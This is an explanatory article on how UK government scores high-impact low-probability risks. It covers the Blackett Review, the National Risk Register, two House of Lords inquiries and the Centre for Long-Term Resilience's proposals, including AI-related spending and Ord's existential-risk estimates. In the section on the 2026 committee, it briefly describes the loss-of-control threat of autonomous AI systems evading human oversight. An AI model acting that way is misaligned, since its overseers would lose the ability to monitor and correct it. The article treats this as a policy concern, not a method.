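# High-impact low-probability risks (HILP) in UK resilience policy, and how AI came under the term

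## What the term means and the 2012 Blackett Review

A high-impact low-probability (HILP) risk is an event that is unlikely to happen in any given period but would be catastrophic if it did. A typical example is a serious accident at a nuclear power station. In the United Kingdom, officials, parliamentarians and resilience specialists use the term in emergency planning when they debate how much a government should do about something that will probably not happen while it is in office. More recently, people have applied the term to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, although it is disputed whether their probability is low.

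A government cannot prepare for everything, and a low probability is a good reason to give a risk lower priority, but it is also a convenient excuse for ignoring one. Whether the HILP label helps governments prepare or helps them avoid preparing depends a good deal on how officials decide that a risk's probability is low.

The term has no fixed wording. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, the main official study of the subject, also uses "low probability high impact" in a recommendation and "low probability, high consequence" in an annex, and never uses the abbreviation HILP. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Centre contributes to UK government planning* (2012) described the same study as an inquiry into "black swan events", which are rare, extremely damaging and predictable only in hindsight. This is a narrower idea,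 because a foreseeable event such as a nuclear accident can be a HILP risk without being a black swan.

### How the government scores a risk

The central document is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal, classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its civil predecessor was the National Risk Assessment (NRA). The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version, with the sensitive parts removed or merged. The Cabinet Office published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

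Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which scores only the risk's reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". According to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials first agree the scenario, then the Cabinet Office's contingencies staff send the department a spreadsheet to fill in with the likelihood and impacts. Standing groups of experts, on subjects from natural hazards to behavioural science, check the results.

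The order matters because assessors narrow the scenario before anyone estimates its probability. They can also choose the wrong scenario in ways that the scores don't show. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), every edition before 2023 based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. The register was therefore still using an influenza-based scenario when the coronavirus pandemic arrived in 2020.

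Likelihood means the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within the assessment period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. Analysts estimate the likelihood of malicious risks from the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Departments score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combine the scores into one. The final likelihood and impact scores each run from 1 to 5 and determine the risk's position on a five-by-five grid called the risk matrix.

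| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact | Deaths (example scale) | Economic cost (example scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

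The likelihood and impact bands come from the 2026 register, and the deaths and costs come from the 2025 edition. The scales can obscure large differences between HILP risks. Their steps are roughly fivefold, so one risk can be several times likelier than another in the same column of the matrix. The top impact band also has no upper limit on deaths, so a disaster that kills two thousand people and one that kills two million both score 5.

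The government has never set a numerical threshold for "low probability" in this term. The 2025 edition of the UK government's risk register explains that even the top likelihood band starts at 25% because all the risks in the NSRA are "relatively low likelihood events". On that loose reading, every risk in the register is low-probability. A stricter and more useful reading includes only risks that score 5 for impact and 1 or 2 for likelihood on the risk matrix.

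Three risks are in that corner in 2026: a large-scale attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an accident at a British civil nuclear site, and a radiation release from a nuclear site abroad. The evidence behind the nuclear scores is fairly solid. The Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident*, an entry in the 2023 register, bases its judgement on the small number of accidents worldwide since commercial nuclear power began in 1956 and on the safety procedures that British regulations require. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the 2023 register gave both nuclear accidents a chance of less than 0.2%.

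The other catastrophic risks are more likely. A failure of the national electricity grid scored 1–5% in 2025, and the UK government's guide for 2026 still calls it "low likelihood", so the term covers a wide range of probabilities. A pandemic scores 5–25%, which the guide labels "High". On the government's figures, a pandemic therefore falls outside the strict definition of a high-impact low-probability event, even though it is the example most people would name first.

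The only other risk in the pandemic's cell of the matrix is a failure of the water supply. A year earlier it was rated a minor risk, with the lowest impact score rather than the highest. The guide attributes the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. A risk's position on the matrix should therefore not be treated as settled. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that only 3.4% of the practitioners surveyed named pandemics or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years.

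### What a small number adds up to

A five-year window suits planners deciding what to buy and whom to train. But it understates rare risks, because most people and institutions expect to be around for longer than five years.

Take a natural hazard in the second band, with a chance p of between 0.2% and 1% in five years. Fifty years contain ten such periods. If the rate holds, and what happens in one period does not affect the next, the chance of at least one event in fifty years is

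1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which comes to about 2% at the lower end and 9.6% at the upper. A risk that looks negligible on the matrix may have nearly a one in ten chance of happening during someone's working life. The same sum for a pandemic, at 5–25% in five years, gives between 40% and 94%.

Malicious risks are scored over two years rather than five, which makes them harder to compare with other risks. At a constant rate, a 1% chance in two years is about a 2.5% chance in five, which belongs one band higher on the five-year scale. A terrorist attack and a flood in the same column are therefore not equally frequent, although the government says it uses one scale to allow like-for-like comparison. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but they are estimates of likelihood over the next few years, not of how seriously to take a risk. The assumption of a constant rate is also questionable, since it suits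 earthquakes much better than risks from a changing technology.

### The volcano and the panel

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted, and its ash closed much of Europe's airspace for days. Geologists knew that Icelandic volcanoes erupt, but neither the 2008 nor the 2010 edition of the National Risk Register had listed volcanic eruptions.

That autumn the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir John Beddington, convened a panel to work out how government could "minimise strategic surprises" from high-impact low-probability risks. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence had commissioned this as a Blackett Review, in which a small group of outside experts considers a technical question, usually about security. The thirteen members included the statistician David Spiegelhalter and Andrew Coburn of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. They met three times in nine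 months, and the Government Office for Science wrote up the results, which were published in January 2012. The report never mentions Eyjafjallajökull, so the eruption is background to the review and not a stated reason for it.

The panel began with the problem of identifying risks, and sorted them by how well experts can identify and understand them. Some would not occur to most people but are reasonably well understood by specialists, such as a storm surge that overtops the Thames Barrier. Others have been identified but are poorly understood; the panel's example was severe space weather. The rest are risks that most, or perhaps all, experts would struggle to identify. The panel thought that a wide and structured consultation of experts could identify most high-impact low-probability risks and characterise their likelihood.

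The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull supports that optimism but also shows its limit. The relevant expertise existed, but the register omitted volcanic eruptions, so that expertise did not reach its readers. Once officials added eruptions, the risk no longer looked especially improbable. The UK government's 2025 edition gives its eruption scenario a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years, with moderate impact. That scenario may differ from the events of 2010, so the comparison is loose, but an event can seem unlikely simply because nobody has assessed it.

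The panel attributed experts' failures to foresee risks mostly to human behaviour. Specialists dislike scenarios outside their "comfort zones" and discount an improbable idea when their colleagues also think it improbable. Before the great Japanese earthquake of 2011, seismologists had not believed that the segment of the fault where it struck could produce an earthquake of that magnitude. An annex discusses what it calls epistemic risk, the risk of being wrong. The usual rules of statistical significance guard against false alarms, even if that means missing real threats. Scientists used to these rules will wait for more data, which is sensible when publishing research but dangerous when a minister must decide whether to evacuate a city. The annex proposes seeking probabilities for unprecedented events from experts who are not acutely afraid of being wrong, but leaves open how to find them.

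### Three ways to put a number on it

The Government Office for Science describes three methods of risk assessment. In the heuristic method, experts give a judgement, often as a traffic-light colour. This suits cases where there are opinions but little data. The deterministic method takes a single scenario, often a defined worst case, and estimates the loss it would cause. For instance, the maximum passenger loss from the crash of a single aircraft is the capacity of an Airbus A380. The probabilistic method covers a range of possible events and estimates how likely each level of loss is.

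Deterministic scenarios are easy to explain but hard to compare. The worst-case flood and the worst-case tornado differ in both likelihood and severity, so they can't be compared on a consistent basis, though the panel noted that risk managers routinely compare such scenarios anyway. The review does not extend this criticism to the matrix, but it applies there too, because the matrix compares dozens of reasonable worst-case scenarios, each of which is a deterministic scenario with a probability attached. If one department excludes more extreme cases than another, its risk will land in a different square because of that choice rather than any difference in the risk itself.

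Probabilistic analysis makes the trade-offs explicit. An event that would cost £50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in five years has an expected loss of £500 million over that period, which a treasury can compare with the cost of prevention. The 1% is hard to estimate when the event has never happened. One annex suggests extrapolating from near-extremes, and gives the example of aircraft that touch down too far along the runway at Heathrow. A deep landing, brake failure and a very wet runway are each manageable alone. The chance of all three together is tiny but above zero, and with more than 230,000 landings a year the airport tests it "rather frequently". Where there are no data, the annex recommends formal procedures for eliciting and combining expert judgement.

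The panel also wanted assessors to show what they do not know. One way to do this is the "Italian flag", a bar divided into green for the evidence that a proposition is true, red for the evidence against it and white for ignorance. If the bar has little green, the rest could be mostly red, which means the risk is improbable, or mostly white, which means it is poorly understood. A single low score on a matrix would hide this difference.

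Risks also interact. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, a tropical storm was striking the area. Rain soaked the fallen ash, and more people died as roofs collapsed under the weight. A register that scores each hazard separately will tend to miss such combinations.

### What the panel recommended

The review addressed seven of its eleven recommendations to every department and four to the Cabinet Office. Many concern expertise. The panel wanted departments to use more outside experts and to work with behavioural scientists and specialists in risk communication. It wanted the Cabinet Office to open the NRA to stronger scientific scrutiny and to have each department keep a database of experts on the risks it was responsible for.

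The panel recommended using probabilistic analysis where available, supplementary approaches to scoring likelihood and impact, and attention to linked or compounding risks. It also called for better early-warning systems, reviews that include near misses, and ways to tell whether mitigation works. The last three recommendations address a weakness peculiar to rare events. Once an organisation has assessed such a risk and written a plan, it tends to consider the matter closed, and years can pass before anything tests the plan.

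The remaining recommendation, the mildest of the eleven, is that government should "continue to ensure" the best balance of resources between high-impact low-probability risks and all others. "Continue" implies that the balance was already right, but the review offers no evidence that it was.

An annex on the NRA process gives some reason for doubt. To enter the assessment, a scenario had to pass a likelihood threshold, which excluded anything officials deemed extremely unlikely. Officials then sorted the remaining risks into groups. Risks of high impact and high probability required specific planning, while those of high impact and low probability "may require a more proportionate approach using existing resources and mechanisms", with ministers making the final judgement. The label therefore marked risks that might not need a plan of their own. There is a reasonable case for this, because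 mass casualties and power cuts call for much the same response whatever causes them, and general capabilities cover causes that no one has thought of. But the approach relies heavily on a probability that the same document describes as hard to estimate, and none of the eleven recommendations would have changed the threshold. A House of Lords committee later found a bias against high-impact, low-probability risks.

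### Renn's six classes

The review's last annex summarises work by the German risk scholar Ortwin Renn that challenges the phrase "high-impact low-probability". Renn thought that damage and probability were too few dimensions for judging a risk. He drew on nine criteria from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which also include how uncertain the estimates are, how long the damage lasts, whether it can be reversed, how long it takes to appear and how unfairly it is distributed. He used these criteria to group risks into six classes, which he named after figures in Greek mythology.

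| Class | Probability | Damage | Examples in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High, and possible to estimate | Floods, earthquakes |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Human interventions in ecosystems |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain, and persistent | Organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High | High, but delayed | Human-caused climate change |
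| Medusa | Low | Low, but frightening | Mobile phone use |

Only the Damocles class is high-impact low-probability in the strict sense: the potential damage is large and well understood, and there is good reason to think it is unlikely to occur at any given time. The Cyclops class is the easiest to confuse with it, because the damage is also large and assessors can estimate it, but they do not know the probability. Calling a Cyclops risk "low probability" is therefore a reassuring guess. For the Pythia and Pandora classes, assessors can only guess at the damage as well.

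The distinction matters in practice because Renn matched the classes to different kinds of management. Damocles and Cyclops risks call mainly for science-based measures, such as reducing the potential for disaster, determining the probability and building resilience. Pythia and Pandora risks call for the precautionary principle, containment and a search for substitutes. Cassandra and Medusa risks largely require public discussion and trust-building. An official who classifies a Pythia risk as "high impact, low probability" will therefore misstate the odds and choose the wrong measures. Under the NRA's 2012 rules, the official might have concluded that existing measures were enough.

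## The House of Lords inquiries into extreme risks

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee examined the same risk assessment system almost ten years after the Blackett panel reported, and criticised it much more sharply. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), concluded that the NSRA "has a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and was not rigorous enough to deserve the confidence placed in it.

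The Lords had appointed the committee in October 2020, during the pandemic's first year, to consider risk assessment and planning for "disruptive national hazards". Lord Arbuthnot chaired it, and its members included the astronomer Lord Rees and a former secretary general of NATO, Lord Robertson. Between November 2020 and June 2021 the committee heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions, including government scientists, insurers, the philosopher Toby Ord and the novelist Robert Harris. It also received 99 written submissions.

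In June 2021 the government let the committee's members read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA, the less highly classified of its two versions. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks, while the 2020 public register listed 38. The members used this access to check their conclusions but published none of what they read. Outsiders can therefore judge the finding of bias only from the committee's account of the method and from what witnesses said about it.

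The committee defined extreme risks as "high-impact events that, if they materialise, would cause widespread damage" to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. The definition does not depend on probability, so it includes both a solar storm on the scale of 1859, which nobody alive has experienced, and climate change, which is already under way. It covers chronic risks, which build up slowly, as well as acute risks, which are sudden emergencies that call for an immediate response. An advantage of this definition is that people can decide whether a risk deserves attention without first agreeing on how likely it is. However, it does not help them decide which extreme risk to spend money on first, and the government still relied on the matrix for that.

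### Where the bias came from

The 2019 NSRA included risks based on how likely they were to occur within two years, whereas the 2017 public register had looked five years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that oversaw the assessment, told the committee that the shorter window let officials build a "more nuanced" story about each risk, because over longer periods they were less certain whether a risk would rise or fall. That is a fair argument about terrorism, where a plot or a new group can change the threat within months, but a poor one about volcanoes. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

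An event that happens on average once a century has about a 2% chance of occurring within two years, 5% within five and 14% within fifteen. Assessing risks over a longer period makes such an event look more worth preparing for, but has less effect on its ranking. In 2019 each likelihood score represented a probability ten times that of the score below it. Going from two years to five multiplies a small probability by two and a half at most, so many risks would have kept the same score. Risks with a constant yearly probability would also have risen together, so their order would have changed little. The length of the period matters most for whether a rare risk is included in the assessment at all, and for risks whose probability is growing.

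The likelihood estimates were a bigger problem. The committee found that for many risks they were uncertain by at least a factor of ten, particularly where there were no statistics, as with malicious attacks. A disaster that would kill 200,000 people has an expected death toll of 200 if its probability is 0.1% and 2,000 if its probability is 1%. Assessors who cannot tell which probability is right cannot say which column of the 2019 matrix the disaster belonged in, but the matrix still showed such risks in a single column.

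This uncertainty is worse for rare risks than for common ones. If officials estimate the probability of a flood at 20%, the true figure can be at most five times higher, but if they estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, the true figure could be fifty times higher and still be only 5%. The uncertainty does not justify ignoring the catastrophe. Even at 0.1%, a catastrophe that would kill 200,000 people has 200 expected deaths, compared with five for an accident that would kill ten people and has a 50% chance of happening. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, warned the committee that people "get caught up in the likelihood" and forget that some very infrequent risks are too damaging to set aside.

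Impact scores had a different flaw, because officials averaged them across seven dimensions. Sir John Beddington, who had convened the Blackett panel, told the committee that this average was not meaningful. A disaster that scored 5 for harm to human welfare and 1 on each of the other six dimensions would average about 1.6, which makes a mass-casualty event look minor. Averaging probably understated such concentrated disasters more than the very largest ones, because an event that kills hundreds of thousands of people will also damage the economy, essential services and much else. Beddington wanted the government to separate the impact scores and publish how much they varied.

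The committee also considered why ministers would neglect a rare risk that officials had scored correctly, and looked to their incentives. Sir David Spiegelhalter, who had also sat on the Blackett panel, and his colleague Alexandra Freeman pointed out that any one major risk will probably not occur during a government's term. A government that prepares for it therefore spends money now on a benefit that is unlikely to arrive in time, and voters may call the money wasted. A once-in-a-century event has only about a 5% chance of happening during a five-year parliament, so a minister who does nothing will probably get away with it. The committee accused the Treasury and spending departments of discouraging long-term preventive spending, and contrasted them with the national security community, where it found a strong emphasis on prevention.

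Secrecy made these habits harder to challenge. Experts from the public bodies that check the natural hazards could not see all of the assessment because some lacked security clearance. Hargreaves said that independent challenge was probably his "highest priority for the next round".

### What the register got wrong about COVID-19

The pandemic is an awkward example of government neglecting improbable disasters, because the government had not thought a pandemic improbable. According to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, the 2017 register gave both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases a likelihood of four out of five. Its estimate for influenza was between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. For an emerging disease, a category that included new coronaviruses, the estimate was several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths.

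The first speaker in the January 2023 Lords debate on the report compared that figure with "some 211,000 deaths", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. The register's upper figure was too low by a factor of more than two thousand.

This error was about impact, so neither a five-year horizon nor a better estimate of the odds would have corrected it. Officials had put the severe scenario under influenza and a mild one under everything else, and then prepared for influenza. Hargreaves recalled "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. According to Millett, senior policymakers reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease causing tens of millions of cases and millions of deaths. The Blackett panel had described the same failing in 2012: experts discount a possibility because their colleagues do.

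The government already knew of weaknesses in its pandemic planning. In 2016 it ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, and concluded that its plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe one. Exercise Alice, held the same year, simulated a large outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus, and raised questions about protective equipment and about quarantine versus self-isolation. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part in Cygnus, told the committee that the EU referendum and Brexit had left a "lack of will" to act on its lessons. One of the 48 pages in the 2018 Biological Security Strategy dealt with implementation.

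Pandemics had been in the government's highest tier of security risks for a decade, yet officials left much of the preparation undone. The low-probability label cannot explain this. A government can also neglect a risk it considers likely if acting on it is expensive and other matters are more urgent.

### The remedies and what became of them

The committee wanted risks assessed over a five-year horizon and reassessed every year. It wanted an additional 15-year assessment for the most serious risks and for those that were chronic, unpredictable or unlikely. It also wanted officials to group risks by Renn's classes, but with plainer names.

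A second matrix would plot impact against vulnerability, alongside the existing one for impact and likelihood. Because it would not depend on guesses about likelihood, a risk that would do great damage and that the country could not cope with would rank among the worst, however improbable it was. But officials can misjudge vulnerability too. In 2019 an international index ranked the UK second in the world for health security, and Hargreaves said the country had found itself "very well prepared" for pandemic influenza. A vulnerability score from that year might have been as reassuring as the likelihood scores the committee criticised, unless it included the findings of Cygnus.

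The proposal for several scenarios per risk addresses the COVID-19 error more directly, and three past and present chief scientific advisers supported it. If the 2017 register had included a severe coronavirus scenario alongside the mild one, planners would at least have had to explain why they were preparing only for the mild one.

The committee proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would audit departments' plans, which the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no power to do.

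The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the report and rejected only two recommendations outright. The government welcomed the proposals on the NSRA and considered them in a wider review of its method, which included a "semi-independent" study by the Royal Academy of Engineering. It promised to consider the new office and its chief further after a review of crisis capabilities and the public inquiry into COVID-19. It worried that a chief risk officer might weaken the accountability of the departments that own the risks. This worry is legitimate, since a department may relax if someone else is watching the risk. But the committee was proposing an auditing role, and departments generally remain responsible for accounts that somebody else audits.

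| Remedy proposed in 2021 | Government response in 2022 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year horizon | Considered in the review of method | Adopted for accidents and natural hazards; two years for malicious risks |
| 15-year assessments | Considered in the review of method | Likelihood scores in the public register cover two or five years |
| Impact–vulnerability matrix | Considered in the review of method | Public matrix still plots impact against likelihood |
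| Several scenarios per risk | Considered in the review of method | Departments score one reasonable worst-case scenario |
| Chief risk officer | Principle of stronger accountability accepted; post left for further consideration | Not created |
| Ministerial sub-committee on resilience | Accepted | Set up by the time of the response |

The government accepted a longer horizon where the argument for it was strongest, but kept Hargreaves's two-year horizon for threats that change quickly. The scoring method still has the two features the committee objected to most, a single scenario and a likelihood score that may be little better than a guess.

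The proposal for a chief risk officer has a longer history. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one peer welcomed the new head of resilience and resilience directorate, and another asked what progress ministers had made in developing the role. An official inside government is not the independent auditor the committee had in mind. In undated evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told another parliamentary committee that the chief risk officer it had called for "has not happened", and that risk owners still needed oversight from someone outside their departments.

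The committee asked for a flexible spending target for resilience. The Cabinet Office committed to very little. It agreed with "the principle of investing in resilience" but left the details to a forthcoming strategy.

### What the 2021 inquiry made of AI

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee took evidence on AI as one of its case studies, alongside biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries, but AI had little influence on its main findings. The report's summary warns that technological advances have raised the threat from malicious use, but neither the summary nor the conclusions and recommendations on the NSRA name AI. The report has boxed sections on climate change, space weather, COVID-19, the Icelandic volcano and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire, but not on AI.

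The most useful idea for AI came from a digital identity programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The programme urged the government to assess the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely, and called the failure to do so "a significant blind spot". The committee agreed and recommended that officials reassess fast-moving risks more than once a year.

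"Low probability" is a less reliable description of a risk that changes quickly. A low score for a nuclear accident rests on decades of operation and will probably still be about right in five years. For a technology that changes every few months, the same score may be reasonable when officials agree it but badly out of date by the time they publish the register. A longer horizon helps only if assessors try to forecast the change. Hargreaves was right that such forecasts are uncertain, but that is a weak reason to look only two years ahead when assessors could update often and show a range.

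In 2021 the government was setting up an office for science and technology strategy, with a team to supply information on emerging technologies. The committee also noted that there were no plans for this team's work to inform the NSRA. The Cabinet Office replied that government would gain from the team's horizon scanning. It also announced a study of how long-term trends, including the use of digital technology, might affect the risks in the NSRA or create new ones.

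### The National Resilience Committee of 2026

The Lords returned to the subject five years later. On 27 January 2026 they appointed a Committee on National Resilience, under Baroness Coussins, to report by 30 November (Hazards Forum, 2026). The committee published *Are we ready?* (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, 2026) on 16 November. It judged the country ill prepared for "potentially catastrophic risks" and thought the government seemed complacent about them.

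In 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee worried about events that might never happen in a minister's career, whereas the 2026 summary mostly covers threats that are already happening. These include hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran that fall short of war, and more than 90,000 attempted cyber attacks a year on the defence system. The summary also describes a dependence on imports that leaves the country without a single antibiotics factory. The main extreme risk in the report is the "polycrisis", in which several emergencies strike together or set one another off. The 2021 committee had made much the same complaint about cascading failures, and both inquiries found that planning has not caught up.

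Governments are easier to persuade about present dangers than remote ones, so the new committee may get further. But rare risks with no hostile state behind them, such as a large solar storm, could be given even lower priority. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission and had given evidence to the earlier inquiry, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in March that a crisis such as the one over oil supplies through the Strait of Hormuz uses up money and attention, and so "pushes resilience and preparedness down the agenda" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). He also doubted that the public register suited anybody's purpose, saying it was a good list of 89 acute risks but too much for a small business to take in.

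The House of Lords National Resilience Committee mainly recommended changes to who is in charge of resilience. It called for a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at the civil service's most senior grade, and for an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. It also wanted a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run stress tests. The Lords had asked for a similar officer in 2021, but this one would sit inside government and support a minister. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a bill on cyber security and resilience had been in development for more than five years, and that the committee thought it fell short of the security standards the country needed.

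The 2026 summary presents AI as something that makes other threats worse. It quotes the Director of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to the development of biological weapons. On that view, AI is a reason to raise the likelihood or impact ratings of risks already in the register, and a separate entry for it would add little. The view leaves out loss of control, in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight without any attacker directing them. The key recommendations in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) do not name AI or low-probability risks either. The closest is a call for stronger domestic expertise in "cyber security and emerging technologies".

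## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the case for extreme risks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in Whitehall, gives AI far more attention than the two Lords committees, which treated it as a side issue. CLTR wants governments to prepare better for extreme risks, which it defines as high-impact threats with global reach. Its examples include pandemics engineered with AI, major accidents caused by AI in critical infrastructure, and a handover of important decisions to AI systems. This definition is narrower than the 2021 committee's because it excludes disasters confined to Britain. Like the committee's, it sets no limit on probability.

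CLTR draws on academic research into existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and on how private companies manage risk. It also credits effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and focuses on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. CLTR gets some of its money from the government, which it also lobbies. The AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, funds CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

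### The 2021 report *Future Proof*

CLTR set out its programme in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), published in June 2021 as the Lords committee was finishing its hearings. Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and his two co-authors ran CLTR. The report argued that Britain was reasonably good at identifying risks but poor at making anyone act on them. It concentrated on biosecurity and AI because policymakers already paid more attention to nuclear weapons and climate change.

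Much of their criticism of the NSRA matches that of the Lords. They said the NSRA tended to leave out future and low-probability risks and lacked a robust test of how well the country would cope. They also criticised the planning that followed the scoring. The government's pandemic influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown, and they knew of no mechanism outside the departments for checking whether such plans were good enough.

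Their remedy was the "three lines of defence", a structure that banks and other large companies use to manage risk. Departments would form the first line, with units of two to six officials in charge of particular extreme risks. The second would be a central Office of Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, which would assign risks to ministers, check departments' plans and rate the country's vulnerability. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of government and accountable to Parliament. Its staff would have security clearance so they could read and challenge confidential assessments, and ideally an endowment would protect it from spending cuts.

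A new unit in the health department might have made little difference to how the UK handled COVID-19, because officials agreed that the next pandemic would be influenza. An independent institute had a better chance of helping. Ord and colleagues point out that the register's estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease did not match academic evidence, so outside experts would have had grounds to object. Giving the auditing role to the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, would have been cheaper, but it would have lacked the institute's expertise.

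In *Three lines of defence*, written evidence to the Lords, Ord priced an earlier version of the plan at £8.26 million a year, half for about fifty staff and half for their first projects. The AI unit would have had three officials and cost £260,000, about half as much as the biological security unit. Ord added that about twenty experts were interested in working in the new bodies and that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. That would have made the plan easier to start, but people from the community campaigning for the institute might have staffed it. Recruiting from a single school of thought would have worked against one of the institute's purposes, which was to reduce groupthink.

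*Future Proof* also put prices on several other proposals for risk management and AI:

| Proposal | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Three lines of defence and an improved NSRA | £8.3 million |
| A team to run frequent crisis exercises | £800,000 |
| A safety regulator for defence software | £5 million |
| Tracking progress in AI | £600,000 |
| Placing AI experts in government and Parliament | £1.5 million |
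| Stress-testing computer and AI systems | £200,000 |
| Computing power for AI safety research and socially useful AI | £35 million |

These add up to about £51 million, two-thirds of it for computing power, which academic researchers could not afford on the scale much AI research needed. Ord and colleagues also wanted Britain to promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so demanding that no system then in development could have met it. Most of these AI proposals were meant to help government understand what was coming. None would have given ministers emergency powers over AI companies, which became CLTR's main demand four years later.

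One proposal from Ord and colleagues was that the Treasury should lower the discount rate in its guidance and acknowledge there that the formula does not work for major disasters. The guidance discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year. At that rate, preventing £1 billion of damage fifty years from now is worth only about £180 million today. Part of the discount reflects an expectation that people will be richer in future, which would not hold after a large enough catastrophe.

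### Why a small probability can deserve priority

The economic case for this spending depends on expected loss, or probability multiplied by damage. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening in the next five years and would kill 200,000 people, while a serious accident has a 20% chance and would kill 1,000. The catastrophe is forty times less likely, but on this measure it is five times as important, with 1,000 expected deaths compared with 200 for the accident.

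The weak point in this comparison is the 0.5% probability estimate. The catastrophe has more expected deaths than the accident only if its probability is above 0.1%, and the Lords found that many official estimates were uncertain by at least a factor of ten. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, the catastrophe's expected deaths range from 100 to 10,000, and at the bottom of that range the accident has more expected deaths.

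However, uncertainty about its probability does not make the catastrophe less important on average. Someone who finds 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% equally plausible should expect about 3,700 deaths, well above the 1,000 that the middle estimate gives, because the 5% figure accounts for most of the average. This is a good reason not to dismiss a risk just because its probability is unknown. But the method is also easy to abuse, since anyone can push a favourite risk up the list by insisting that a high figure cannot be ruled out.

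Expected loss also leaves out how much spending would reduce each risk. If £10 million could halve the chance of the accident, it would save 100 expected lives. If the same sum could cut the chance of the catastrophe by only a twentieth, it would save 50. The money would then be better spent on preventing the accident, even though the accident has the smaller expected loss.

Ord and colleagues compared their costs with those of COVID-19, which they put at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. On that figure, the £8.3 million structure would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another such disaster by about 1 in 36,000. The £300 billion is generous, because it is the rise in the forecast government deficit, and even a well-prepared country would have borrowed heavily. But if better preparation could have saved only a tenth of it, the required reduction would still be about 1 in 3,600.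 A change that small would not show up in any record of disasters, so nobody could tell whether fifty people had achieved it, and the government would have to judge the new bodies by the quality of their plans and exercises.

### Low in a year, high in a century

By the expected-loss argument, a risk can be worth acting on even if its probability is low. But Ord told the Lords that extreme risks "are not low in their probability". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributed more of that risk to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, than to all other causes combined.

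| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord called these "rough personal estimates" and said that other experts would differ. The estimates are much weaker evidence than the official score for a nuclear accident, because an existential catastrophe has never happened, so there is no past frequency to check them against.

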